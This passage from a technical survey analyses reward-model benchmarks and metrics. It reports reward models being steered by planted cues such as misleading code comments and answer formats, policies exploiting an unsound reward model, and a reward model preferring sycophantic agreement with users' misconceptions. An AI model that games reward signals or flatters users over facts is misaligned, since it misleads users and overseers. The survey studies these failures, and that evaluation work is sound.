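A larger K helps with four responses but hurts with five, because a larger draw is more likely to include the incorrect response scored 2.5, which is selected whenever it appears. Frick and colleagues found that on MBPP-Plus, the curves for many reward models also turn down as K grows.

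Three numbers summarize each curve: its highest point, its value at K = 32, and the average squared gap in g between the chosen response and the best one available. Since g is either 0 or 1, the third number is the share of draws in which a correct response was available but the reward model chose an incorrect one, averaged over K. This share is about 10% for the four responses and 54% for the five.

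Pairwise accuracy can be high even when the top-ranked response is wrong. For example, if a reward model ranks 16 correct and 16 incorrect responses perfectly except that it puts one incorrect response first, it orders 240 of the 256 correct-incorrect pairs correctly (94%), but best-of-32 returns a wrong answer. Conversely, a reward model that puts one correct response first and the other 15 below all the incorrect ones orders only 6% of the pairs correctly, but best-of-32 returns a correct answer.

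Best-of-K accuracy can rise slowly as K grows, as the PPE results in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) show. The two versions of the paper's reward model put about 63% of the correctness pairs in the right order. Their best-of-K accuracy, averaged over the five benchmarks, was 51.2% with two candidates, 56.2% with eight, 57.4% with 16 and 57.6% with 32. Every PPE prompt has at least one correct response among its 32, so a perfect reward model would reach 100% with all 32 candidates.

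Frick and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Choose a threshold t and mark every response that scores above it as correct. The true positive rate is the share of correct responses above t, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses above t. Lowering t from the highest score to the lowest traces a curve of one rate against the other, and the area under it (AUC) has a simple meaning:

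AUC = P(r(correct) > r(incorrect)) + ½ P(r(correct) = r(incorrect))

for one correct and one incorrect response drawn at random. On a single prompt without tied scores, this is the same as pairwise accuracy over all the pairs, so the AUC for the four responses above is 75%.

The two measures differ when evaluators pool many prompts, because AUC then compares a correct response to one prompt with an incorrect response to another. Raw scores aren't comparable between prompts, so Frick and colleagues rescale them within each prompt first:

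rescaled score = (r − lowest r) / (highest r − lowest r)

Rescaling turns the four scores, from highest to lowest, into 1, 0.75, 0.29 and 0. The top response always gets 1, even on a prompt where the reward model gave the candidates similar scores. The pooled figure therefore depends partly on the rescaling.

Language-model judges can't easily rank 32 responses at once, so Frick and colleagues compared these judges with scalar reward models on the five pairs per prompt. For PPE, most later papers report only pairwise accuracy, which is the easiest measure to compare with other benchmarks but gives no extra weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking.

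### Crossing correctness with style

Even when one model writes both responses, style can still correlate with correctness, as the length-only baseline's 31% on MBPP-Plus shows. *RM-Bench* (2024) controls style directly. Each prompt has three correct and three incorrect responses, one of each in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown such as headings and bullet points. The evaluator compares every correct response with every incorrect one, giving nine comparisons. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes how these comparisons fall into three levels of difficulty.

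| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A comparison is hard when the incorrect response has the more elaborate style and easy when the correct one does. A reward model that prefers the more elaborate style, and guesses when neither response is more elaborate, would get 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as a reward model that guesses every time, so readers need the three separate figures as well as the average.

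When *RM-Bench* came out, the best average was about 70%, and most reward models scored below 50% on the hard comparisons. Some later models had similar averages, with scores that varied widely by difficulty. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, for example, got 88.9% on easy comparisons, 71.9% on normal and 42.1% on hard, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the same company's newer reward models.

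RM-Bench uses several kinds of labels. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) breaks down the benchmark's 1,327 prompts. Unit tests decide the labels for 228 code prompts, and known answers decide them for 529 mathematics prompts. For 129 chat prompts, the builders made the incorrect version by inserting factual errors into a GPT-4o response, the method Frick and colleagues criticise. The remaining 441 are safety prompts, where the "correct" response is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it only sounds alarming, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

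The overall score hides differences between domains. In *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a reward model scores 73.1% on chat, 75.9% on mathematics, 63.2% on code and 92.4% on safety. Its overall score of 76.1% is the plain average of the four, so the 129 chat prompts count as much as the 529 mathematics prompts. Without safety, the average would be 70.7%.

### Pairs from harder questions

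*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) turned difficult existing datasets in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into correctness pairs. As in PPE, one model wrote both responses in a pair (*FastGuide*, 2026). In 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on the benchmark. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the set as 350 pairs and reports that reward models scored 59–64%.

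Evaluators show each pair of responses to a language-model judge twice, in opposite orders, because judges often favour whichever response comes first or second. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so order doesn't affect it. If an evaluator counts a verdict that changes with the order as an error, a judge that guesses will be right only 25% of the time. This may be why a few generative reward models score below 50%. J1-Llama-8B, for example, scores 42.0% in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

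JudgeBench's four subjects vary widely in size. The percentages that Liu and colleagues report for each subject are consistent with 154 knowledge pairs, 98 reasoning pairs, 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, 350 in total. They give the four subjects equal weight in the overall score, so one coding pair moves it by 0.6 percentage points and one knowledge pair by less than 0.2.

In their breakdown, different kinds of judge also do well on different subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got all the coding pairs right at its highest setting but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which outputs only a score, got 85.7% of the coding pairs and 79.9% of the knowledge pairs. Long reasoning probably helps more when a judge can work out the answer than when it has to remember a fact.

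### One correct response in four

RewardBench 2 (titled *RewardEval* in its ICLR 2026 entry) replaces most pairs with sets of four responses, one of which is correct. The reward model must give the correct response the highest score, so guessing gets 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format to leave more room between strong reward models and chance. In their tests, leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

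As with RewardMATH, part of such a drop comes from the format. With three incorrect responses per prompt, a pairwise accuracy of 90% corresponds to between 70% and 90% in the new format, depending on whether the misranked pairs are spread over many prompts or concentrated on a few. *RM-OPD* splits each set of four back into three pairs, so its figures for RewardBench 2 will usually be higher than the official score for the same reward model, and the two shouldn't go in the same table.

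The sixth domain, called Ties, works differently. It has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Reward models should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. Malik and colleagues combine two conditions:

lowest correct score > highest incorrect score

(lowest correct − highest incorrect) > (highest correct − lowest correct)

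If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, the reward model meets both conditions, because the gap between "green" and the incorrect answer, "brown", is 1.6, while the gap between the two correct answers is 0.4. If "green" scores only 1.2, the model still meets the first condition but fails the second, because "green" is then 0.2 above "brown" and 1.8 below "red". Ties is the only part of these benchmarks that penalises a reward model for how it scores one correct answer relative to another.

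The final score is the plain average of the six domains, although their labels have very different origins.

| Domain | Prompts | What decides the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program tests the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rubrics, with half the examples checked by hand |
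| Focus | 495 | The method of production: the incorrect responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The builders wrote the examples by hand with help from models |

A program decides the label only in precise instruction following, which has 160 of the 1,865 prompts. Even there, correctness can conflict with quality, since it isn't clear whether a poor response that obeys the constraint is better than a good one that breaks it. To prevent this, Malik and colleagues took all four responses from the same model and removed constraints that tended to ruin the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

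For mathematics, the reference answer is the most common one among five answers sampled from each of eight models. A small language model then judged which responses matched it. Most of the models can make the same mistake, and the small model also makes mistakes, so people checked every example. These labels are probably among the most reliable in the benchmark.

The factuality labels are weaker. GPT-4o first sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the builders kept the set if this was the one GPT-4o had marked accurate. Claude's agreement confirms which response is the most accurate of the four, but it doesn't establish that this response is free of errors or that the other three contain any.

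Malik and colleagues also tested the two labellers as reward models. GPT-4o picked the gold response for only 56.8% of the factuality prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked it for 73.3%, although it had earlier endorsed every label in the set. Their task as reward models was different from labelling. They either chose the best response overall or rated each response from 1 to 10, and the ratings often produced ties. The low figures may therefore reflect the change of task as well as unreliable labels. Either way, a ten-point gain in factuality means closer agreement with two language models' earlier verdicts, rather than with a program, as in instruction following.

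Malik and colleagues used responses from 20 language models. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were trained from, so taking all the responses from one model could give related reward models an advantage. For factuality, they tried both mixing models within each set of responses and using a single model per set. Scores on the two versions correlated at above 0.85 and neither version was clearly harder, which suggests that mixing models did little harm there.

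### The best scores in 2026

Scores have risen substantially since these benchmarks appeared. The table compares the best results from around each benchmark's release with those of the strongest Skywork-Reward-V2 model from 2025 and the highest results for newly tested systems in several 2026 papers.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Best around release | Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | New results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
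| RewardBench | 50% | – | 97.8% | 86.1% (Chen and colleagues) |
| PPE, correctness | 50% | 69% | 87.2% | 63.8% (Wang and colleagues) |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 70.1% | 96.0% | 91.5% (Skill-RM) |
| JudgeBench | 50% or less | 64% (reward models) | 83.4% | 85.2% (Skill-RM), 93.5% (Kimi-K3) |
| RewardBench 2 | About 25% | 77.2% | 86.5% | 85.0% (Skill-RM), 94.4% (Kimi-K3) |

The Skill-RM figures are from *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a language-model judge instructions and resources suited to each kind of comparison. The JudgeBench figure is for the larger version of Skill-RM. The Kimi-K3 figures are from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of general-purpose language models as judges.

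RewardBench is saturated. When a model scores 97.8%, label errors could account for much of the remaining 2.2%. Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% brought no consistent gains on seven newer benchmarks. They also found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. RM-Bench is close to saturation too. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 93.5% even on the hard comparisons, where most of its predecessors scored below chance.

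Scores on PPE still have room to improve. Comparing the earlier 69% with the later 87.2% appears fair, because Liu and colleagues' figures for older reward models closely match the original pairwise results (63.0% against 63% for InternLM2-20B, for example). Some of the rise could still come from leakage, which Frick and colleagues name as a limitation because the prompts come from well-known benchmarks that may have entered the training data.

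RewardBench 2 is saturated in only some domains. The Skywork model that scores 86.5% overall gets 99.2% on Focus and 97.3% on Safety, but 87.9% on factuality, 83.1% on mathematics and 67.8% on precise instruction following. It averages 79.6% on the last three, which have correctness labels. Scores are therefore easiest to raise further in these domains, where a program decides the label or people have checked the answer.

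Kimi-K3's 94.4% would be a large advance on this if it covers all six domains in the official format. However, *JudgeProfile* gives two figures for each judge on each benchmark, and some pairs are far apart. Kimi-K3 has 94.4% and 93.7% on RewardBench 2, but 93.5% and 80.5% on JudgeBench, and 83.6% and 99.7% on RM-Bench. All the JudgeBench figures that can be compared this way are multiples of 1/154, which suggests that they cover only the 154 knowledge pairs. If so, the 93.5% should be compared with the 79.9% that the best Skywork model gets on those pairs. The knowledge part of JudgeBench may soon be saturated for reward models, though the benchmark as a whole doesn't look saturated.

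Small differences between the top models' scores mean little. *Skill-RM* reports RewardBench 2 scores of 85.0% for Skill-RM and 84.1% for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. A rough calculation from the domain sizes gives each score a sampling error of about two points in either direction, mostly from the three smallest domains.

Claims to have the best reward model also depend on which other models a paper includes in its comparison. Chen and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results for RightDiff, with 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, and say that it surpasses all open-source reward models. Their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose best model had scored 97.8% and 96.0% on the same benchmarks a year earlier.

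## What a reward model relies on when it picks the correct answer

A reward model can pick the correct response without noticing what is wrong with the other one, as one that always chose the shorter program often would on PPE's code pairs. A reward model that only partly relies on such a cue can look better still. Suppose it recognises the correct response in a share k of pairs and follows the cue in the rest, and that the cue points to the correct response in a share q of those. Then

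pairwise accuracy = k + (1 − k)q

With k = 50% and q = 80%, the score is 90%. If the evaluator rebuilds the pairs so that the cue always points to the wrong response, q falls to zero and the same reward model scores 50%. The evaluator can't separate k from q using a single score, but can do so by changing the cue and measuring how the score changes.

The most obvious cues a reward model can use are length and format. Confident wording is another, if the model that wrote the responses hedges more when it is wrong. A correct solution to a standard problem also tends to resemble the many correct solutions in a reward model's training data. Internal consistency is a cue too, but unlike the others it is part of being correct. A reward model that checks only whether each line follows from the last will catch 7 × 12 = 74 in the pencil problem, but it will miss the error in a response that uses 8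 boxes instead of 7 and correctly calculates 96 − 59 = 37.

### Changing the text but not the right answer

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) edits pairs from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. The edits include typos, paraphrases, quotation marks around the text, and changes specific to code, mathematics and safety. The paper tests ten of the leading reward models of December 2024, seven scalar and three generative.

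In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always gives it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore score 100% by checking only for the box. In one edit, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the answers unchanged. The table shows how this edit and four edits to Python programs affected four of the ten models. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the edit, in percent.

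| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Critic-70B | Self-taught-evaluator-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: swap the answer formats | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 | 84 → 79 |
| Code: rename variables and remove spaces | 93 → 91 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 96 | 98 → 96 |
| Code: comment "bad" on every line of both | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 | 98 → 94 |
| Code: "bad" on the correct program, "good" on the incorrect one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 63 |
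| Code: append the other program where it never runs | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 | 98 → 81 |

The first Skywork model's choice depended on the format in at least 22% of the mathematics pairs. After the swap, the format favors the wrong answer, but the model still scored 73%, well above chance, so it was also using something else. That could be the mathematics or the human style of the correct solutions, which the swap doesn't change. InternLM2's score barely changed, so the two reward models relied on the format to very different degrees, despite scoring almost the same on the original pairs.

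The comments had a larger effect. When they contradicted the truth, accuracy fell to between 10% and 63% across all ten models. Putting "bad" on both programs added the same clutter but lowered most models' accuracy only a little, so the reward models were evidently following what the comments claimed about the code. A cue can therefore override a reward model's judgement of code, but ordinary benchmark programs don't have misleading comments on every line, so this result doesn't show that the original 93–99% accuracy came from cues. The small effect of renaming variables is some evidence that it didn't come from variable names or layout.

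Brittleness also affected the ranking of the reward models. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On RewardBench's code and mathematics pairs, this lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.9% on the original pairs but raised it from 65.9% to 69.1% on the edited ones. Someone choosing between the two models by their accuracy on the original pairs would therefore have picked the more brittle one. A later paper, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), reuses the edits to compare methods of training reward models built from the Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 language models.

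### Taking away the question

A solution is correct only as an answer to a particular question, so a reward model that judges correctness should need to see the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four reward models trained to estimate the probability that a mathematics solution is correct. This training makes them closer to Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers than to models trained on people's choices. The researchers deleted the question in one condition, and in another they shuffled the questions so that each solution appeared with the wrong one. They also changed the numbers in the question, or cut some or all of the solution's steps.

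Deleting the question changed the scores less than the other edits did. To test whether the remaining changes mattered, the researchers ran best-of-N selection and measured how often the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

| What the reward model sees | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama 8B (outcome version), best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one response | 64.4% | 24.8% |
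| Question and solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 64.7% | 24.0% |

The Llama column is more informative than the Skywork result because selection gained 10.4 points there, compared with only three for Skywork. Deleting the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points, or 29% of the gain, which is more than the "minor" loss the paper describes. In the Skywork result, the reward model does almost as well without the question, but the 0.2-point loss is an average of larger changes in both directions (accuracy fell by two points on one set of problems and rose by 2.6 on another).

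The paper concludes that reward models check whether a solution is coherent, and that the role of understanding the problem "is overstated". The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to accept because a solution usually repeats most of the question. Anyone who reads "7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 59 = 25" can check the arithmetic without knowing that it is about pencils, so if most wrong solutions contain arithmetic errors, seeing the question adds little. The reward models also used the question when they had it. Changing its numbers moved their scores a lot, especially on grade-school problems, as it should, because a solution that was correct for the original question is usually wrong for the changed one.

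The reward models' scores changed most when the researchers removed every step and left only the final answer. A reward model that solved the problem itself could grade a response that contained only "25". These models seem to need the written steps, so they are likely to have trouble catching a wrong answer supported by consistent steps. A benchmark can show this weakness only if enough of its incorrect responses are consistent but wrong.

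### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write reasons for their verdicts, and these reasons can be tested too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) calls a verdict spuriously correct if it picks the right response but the written reasons miss what makes that response better. In the paper's example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model compares a sympathetic response with a clinical, slightly scolding one. It picks the sympathetic response but gives its bullet points as the reason.

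To measure this, they needed a reference explanation for every pair. They used three datasets. HelpSteer3 consists of preference pairs with reasons written by human experts, and Gemini-3-Pro merged the experts' comments into one explanation. RewardBench 2 and the human-vote part of PPE have labels but no reasons, so Gemini-3-Pro saw which response was better and wrote an explanation of why. Gemini-3-Pro then read each reward model's reasons, picked out the decisive points in the reference explanation, and checked whether the reward model had named them. Two measures come out of this:

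spurious correctness = right verdicts with unsound reasons / all right verdicts

fidelity score = right verdicts with sound reasons / all verdicts

Lai and colleagues first compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on RewardBench 2, which they split into pairs. The models picked the right response 88.5% and 87.9% of the time, respectively, but their reasons were unsound in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. The researchers then trained a policy, Qwen3-8B, separately with each reward model. The policy received +1 when the reward model preferred its response to a fixed reference response, and −1 when it didn't or when the response was too long. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside benchmarks the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B deteriorated sharply.

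They also trained two copies of Qwen3-14B further as reward models, rewarding one for any right verdict and the other only for right verdicts with sound reasons. The last column below gives the average score over eight benchmarks of a policy trained with each reward model. The policy averaged 53.9 before that training.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2: right | Share unsound | HelpSteer3: right | Share unsound | Policy's average |
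|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | 74.7% | 59.0% | Deteriorated |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1% | 29.0% | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 14.6% | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 92.6% | 3.4% | 76.0% | 11.7% | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 92.0% | 1.7% | 78.1% | 5.6% | – |

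Some spurious correctness is luck. When a reward model guesses between two responses, its lucky guesses will be about as common as its mistakes. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B made mistakes on 11.5% of pairs, so lucky guesses should account for about 11.5 / 88.5, or 13%, of its right verdicts. Its measured rate of spurious correctness is nearly three times that. On HelpSteer3, guessing would explain about 35 points of Qwen3-14B's 40% rate but only about 34 points of RRM-32B's 59%. The rest of RRM-32B's rate suggests that it was following cues that often pointed to the right answer, unless its explanations were worse than its judgement.

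The two-way choice also helps explain why this problem is worse for judges than for solvers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models solving competition mathematics problems very rarely reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, because a faulty derivation can end in many different wrong answers. When models compared pairs from HelpSteer3, they often gave the right verdict with a flawed critique.

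Rewarding verdicts alone made the reasons worse while accuracy went up slightly. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained RightDiff. Training on verdicts alone raised their model's RewardBench score from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered its score on RM-Bench, which controls for style, from 73.5% to 71.8%. Spurious correctness rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. When they also rewarded the model for citing the right differences between the responses, both scores rose and spurious correctness fell to 5.1%. Here too, another model wrote the reference evidence.

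### How much the R-Align results can bear

Lai and colleagues report that label accuracy, their name for pairwise accuracy, hardly predicts how well the trained policy performs. Across seven reward models, label accuracy's correlation with the policy's average score was 0.366 on HelpSteer3, 0.382 on RewardBench 2 and 0.220 on PPE. The fidelity score's correlations were 0.947, 0.924 and 0.963.

Those low figures depend heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of about 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for label accuracy, against 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for the fidelity score. So label accuracy was a decent guide among these six closely related models, all built on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, but it failed badly on RRM-32B. That failure arguably matters most, since developers want a benchmark to detect this kind of reward model. But it is only one case, and RRM-32B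 differs from the others in size and training as well as in the quality of its reasons. The researchers suggest that the policy learned to exploit the cues RRM-32B was following, but they don't identify those cues in the policy's responses.

A higher fidelity score also doesn't always go with a better policy. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score on all three datasets, yet the policy trained with it scored slightly higher (59.4 against 59.1). That gap is small enough to be noise, which is a reason not to rely on a correlation over seven points.

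The correlations are mostly about how well a reward model improves open-ended chat. The best policy, with an average score of 61.7, improved on all three conversational benchmarks but scored slightly lower than before on the other five, which test mathematics, science, code and precise instructions. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, rose from 26.5 to 60.2, while its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition fell from 77.6 to 76.5.

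A more basic problem is that Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, judged whether other models agreed with them, and got the lowest rate of spurious correctness. Its low rate is bound to come partly from agreeing with itself. For two of the three datasets, it was told to justify the label it was given and to fall back on tone or formatting if it found no material difference, so it would have written a plausible explanation for a wrong label too. The researchers compared its judgements with people's on 53 correct verdicts by one reward model, all from HelpSteer3. The agreement was good (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but 53 cases from one dataset are weak evidence about the other two. But GPT-5-thinking, which comes from a different company, also had low rates, so the measure isn't only measuring similarity to Gemini.

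It isn't clear how far the results apply to correctness pairs. HelpSteer3 and the PPE votes are preference data, while RewardBench 2 is mixed. *R-Align* leaves out the Ties prompts from RewardBench 2, and about 46% of the rest test factuality, mathematics or precise instructions, but it doesn't report results for these three categories separately. Every reward model except Gemini-3-Pro had its lowest rate of unsound reasons on RewardBench 2, which would make sense if an objective error is easier to name than a difference in tone.

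The reasons a model writes may also differ from what produced its verdict. A reward model could detect a wrong calculation but write only about clarity, or judge by clarity but write about the calculation. Editing the input directly tests what the verdict depends on, and it works for scalar models, which write no reasons. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, it would be useful to know whether reward models that often give unsound reasons also do badly on the edited inputs in *reWordBench*.

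### Reasons that people wrote

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, avoid part of the Gemini problem by using human reasons as the standard. They took HelpSteer3 pairs, had GPT-5 split each expert's comments into three to seven separate points, and asked 19 language models to judge the pairs and list their five most important reasons. Another model matched each judge's reasons to the human points, using each reason only once so that one vague remark couldn't match several specific points. A judge's score is the average share of the human points it found.

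OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for its reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, the user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. The expert objected that the losing response left out the product's name, ran over 100 characters and used hashtags. o3 identified the missing name and the excess length. o3-mini instead praised the winning response for its emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". Both models got full marks for the verdict, though o3-mini had relied on the heading without checking the length. It might well have accepted a 150-character response with the same heading.

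Even the best models found only about 40% of the human points. This figure overstates how poorly they did, because five reasons can't cover six or seven points, and a judge may have a good reason that the expert didn't mention. The comparison between models is more reliable, because replacing the model that did the matching with a stronger one left the scores almost unchanged, and the ranking was similar on a separate set of creative-writing pairs with different annotators.

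### When known answers expose a cue

Known answers are also one of the best tools for finding these problems. *reWordBench* can count a changed verdict on the commented programs as an error only because the comments don't affect which program is correct. If the label were a human vote, the evaluator would have to check whether the comments had also changed which program people preferred.

What a reward model relies on matters most when a wrong answer would please the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states a common misconception. The reward model had to choose between a response that agreed with the user and one that corrected them. It preferred the agreeable response to a correction with no explanation about 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the facts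 did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still preferred the agreeable response almost half the time.

People also sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with the misconception, so a reward model that learned this preference from voters would score well against their votes. It would score badly against the facts, because the evaluators built every pair so that agreeing with the user was wrong, which sets q to zero in the formula above. *reWordBench* later used the same design with misleading comments, where a program's own comments describe it as good and the reward model has to disregard them.

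This kind of test only finds cues that the evaluator thought to make conflict with the correct answer, and it only works on questions that have one. If a user asks for an opinion on their poem or their plan to open a restaurant, a reward model can favour the flattering response just as strongly, but no checker can mark that response wrong.

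## What correctness labels omit in code and mathematics

Suppose a policy writes four programs in response to a prompt for a Python function that removes repeated items from a list and keeps the rest in order. Program A has clear variable names and records the items it has already seen, so a list of 100,000 different items takes 100,000 look-ups. Program B compares each item with every earlier one, which takes about five billion comparisons for the same list. Program C uses B's slow method in one long line, with variables named a, b and c. Program D is as tidy as A but loses the last item. The checker's tests use short lists, so A, B and C pass and D fails. Two imaginary reward models give the programs these scores.

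| Program | Checker's verdict | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast, readable) | Correct | 3 | 1 |
| B (slow, readable) | Correct | 2 | 2 |
| C (slow, unreadable) | Correct | 1 | 3 |
| D (loses an item) | Incorrect | 0 | 0 |

Pairing each correct program (A, B and C) with the incorrect one (D) gives three pairs. Both reward models rank all three pairs correctly, so both have 100% pairwise accuracy and pick a correct program in best-of-4 selection. But the first picks A and the second picks C. A policy trained with the second would learn to write slow, unreadable programs, even though the reward model's pairwise accuracy would still be 100%.

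This happens because the gold labels rank every correct response above every incorrect one but don't rank responses within either group. If 16 of 32 attempts at a problem are correct, the labels rank 256 of the 496 possible pairs and leave 240 unranked. The Ties questions in RewardBench 2 do compare correct answers with each other, but they favor reward models that give those answers similar scores. That is appropriate when the answers are colors of the rainbow, but not when they are A and C.

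The share of unlabelled pairs grows as the policy's accuracy rises above 50%. If each attempt is correct with probability p, a random pair contains one correct and one incorrect response with probability 2p(1 − p), and two correct responses with probability p². Half of all pairs have a label when p is 50%, but only 18% do when p is 90%, and 81% then contain two correct responses. With a strong policy, a reward model therefore mostly chooses between correct responses, a choice that correctness pairs don't test.

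### Why maintainers turn down code that passes

The missing ranking of correct responses matters only if those responses differ much in quality. In software, a project's maintainers already judge quality when they decide which proposed changes to merge. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers from three Python projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran on five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them where any patch came from.

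The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. The projects had originally merged all of these, so the other 32% shows how much a decision depends on the reviewer and the occasion. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models still scored an average of 24 points higher on the automatic tests than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7 points). About half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

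For each rejected patch, the maintainers chose a main reason, which was that it didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the last reason concerns differences in quality among correct patches. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug is mislabeled, which is again a problem of weak tests. So "about half" overstates the share of sound patches that the maintainers rejected for quality. The mix of reasons also varied by model. According to METR, Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of them failed only on code quality rather than on the tests. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

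The rejections don't seem to be due to fussiness. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR repeated the analysis with a threshold of 80% progress, which about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores were again roughly half their test scores. The gap varied by project and was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences could reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

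METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a review. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may differ for current ones.

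The result means that a reward model needs to do more than pick a passing patch. Suppose half of all passing patches are good enough to merge, and an agent has written four passing patches for one issue. A reward model that identifies correct patches perfectly but chooses among them at random will pick a mergeable one half the time. If the patches were independent, at least one of the four would be mergeable 94% of the time. The real figure is lower because patches for the same issue tend to share faults, but correctness pairs can't detect any improvement above 50%.

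METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 examined what code can lack even when it passes its tests. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. The agent passed all the tests from the original human patch in 38% of its runs, though the margin of error is 19 percentage points because there were so few issues. METR's researchers reviewed 15 runs by hand and found that none of the patches could be merged without changes.

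| Fault | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Passing runs mostly had the core function right, but other faults were about as common in them as in failing runs. Four runs are too few to establish a rate, both projects have unusually strict standards, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. Still, if the pattern holds, knowing that a patch passes does little to help predict whether it is documented or tidy.

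### Reward models and pairs of working programs

People can agree on how to rank correct programs. In *FunPRM* (2026), three computer science researchers compared two systems' programs on 100 problems that both had solved, judging only readability. They consistently preferred the paper's own system, which had been told to divide its work into functions. There is now also a direct test of whether reward models can make such judgements.

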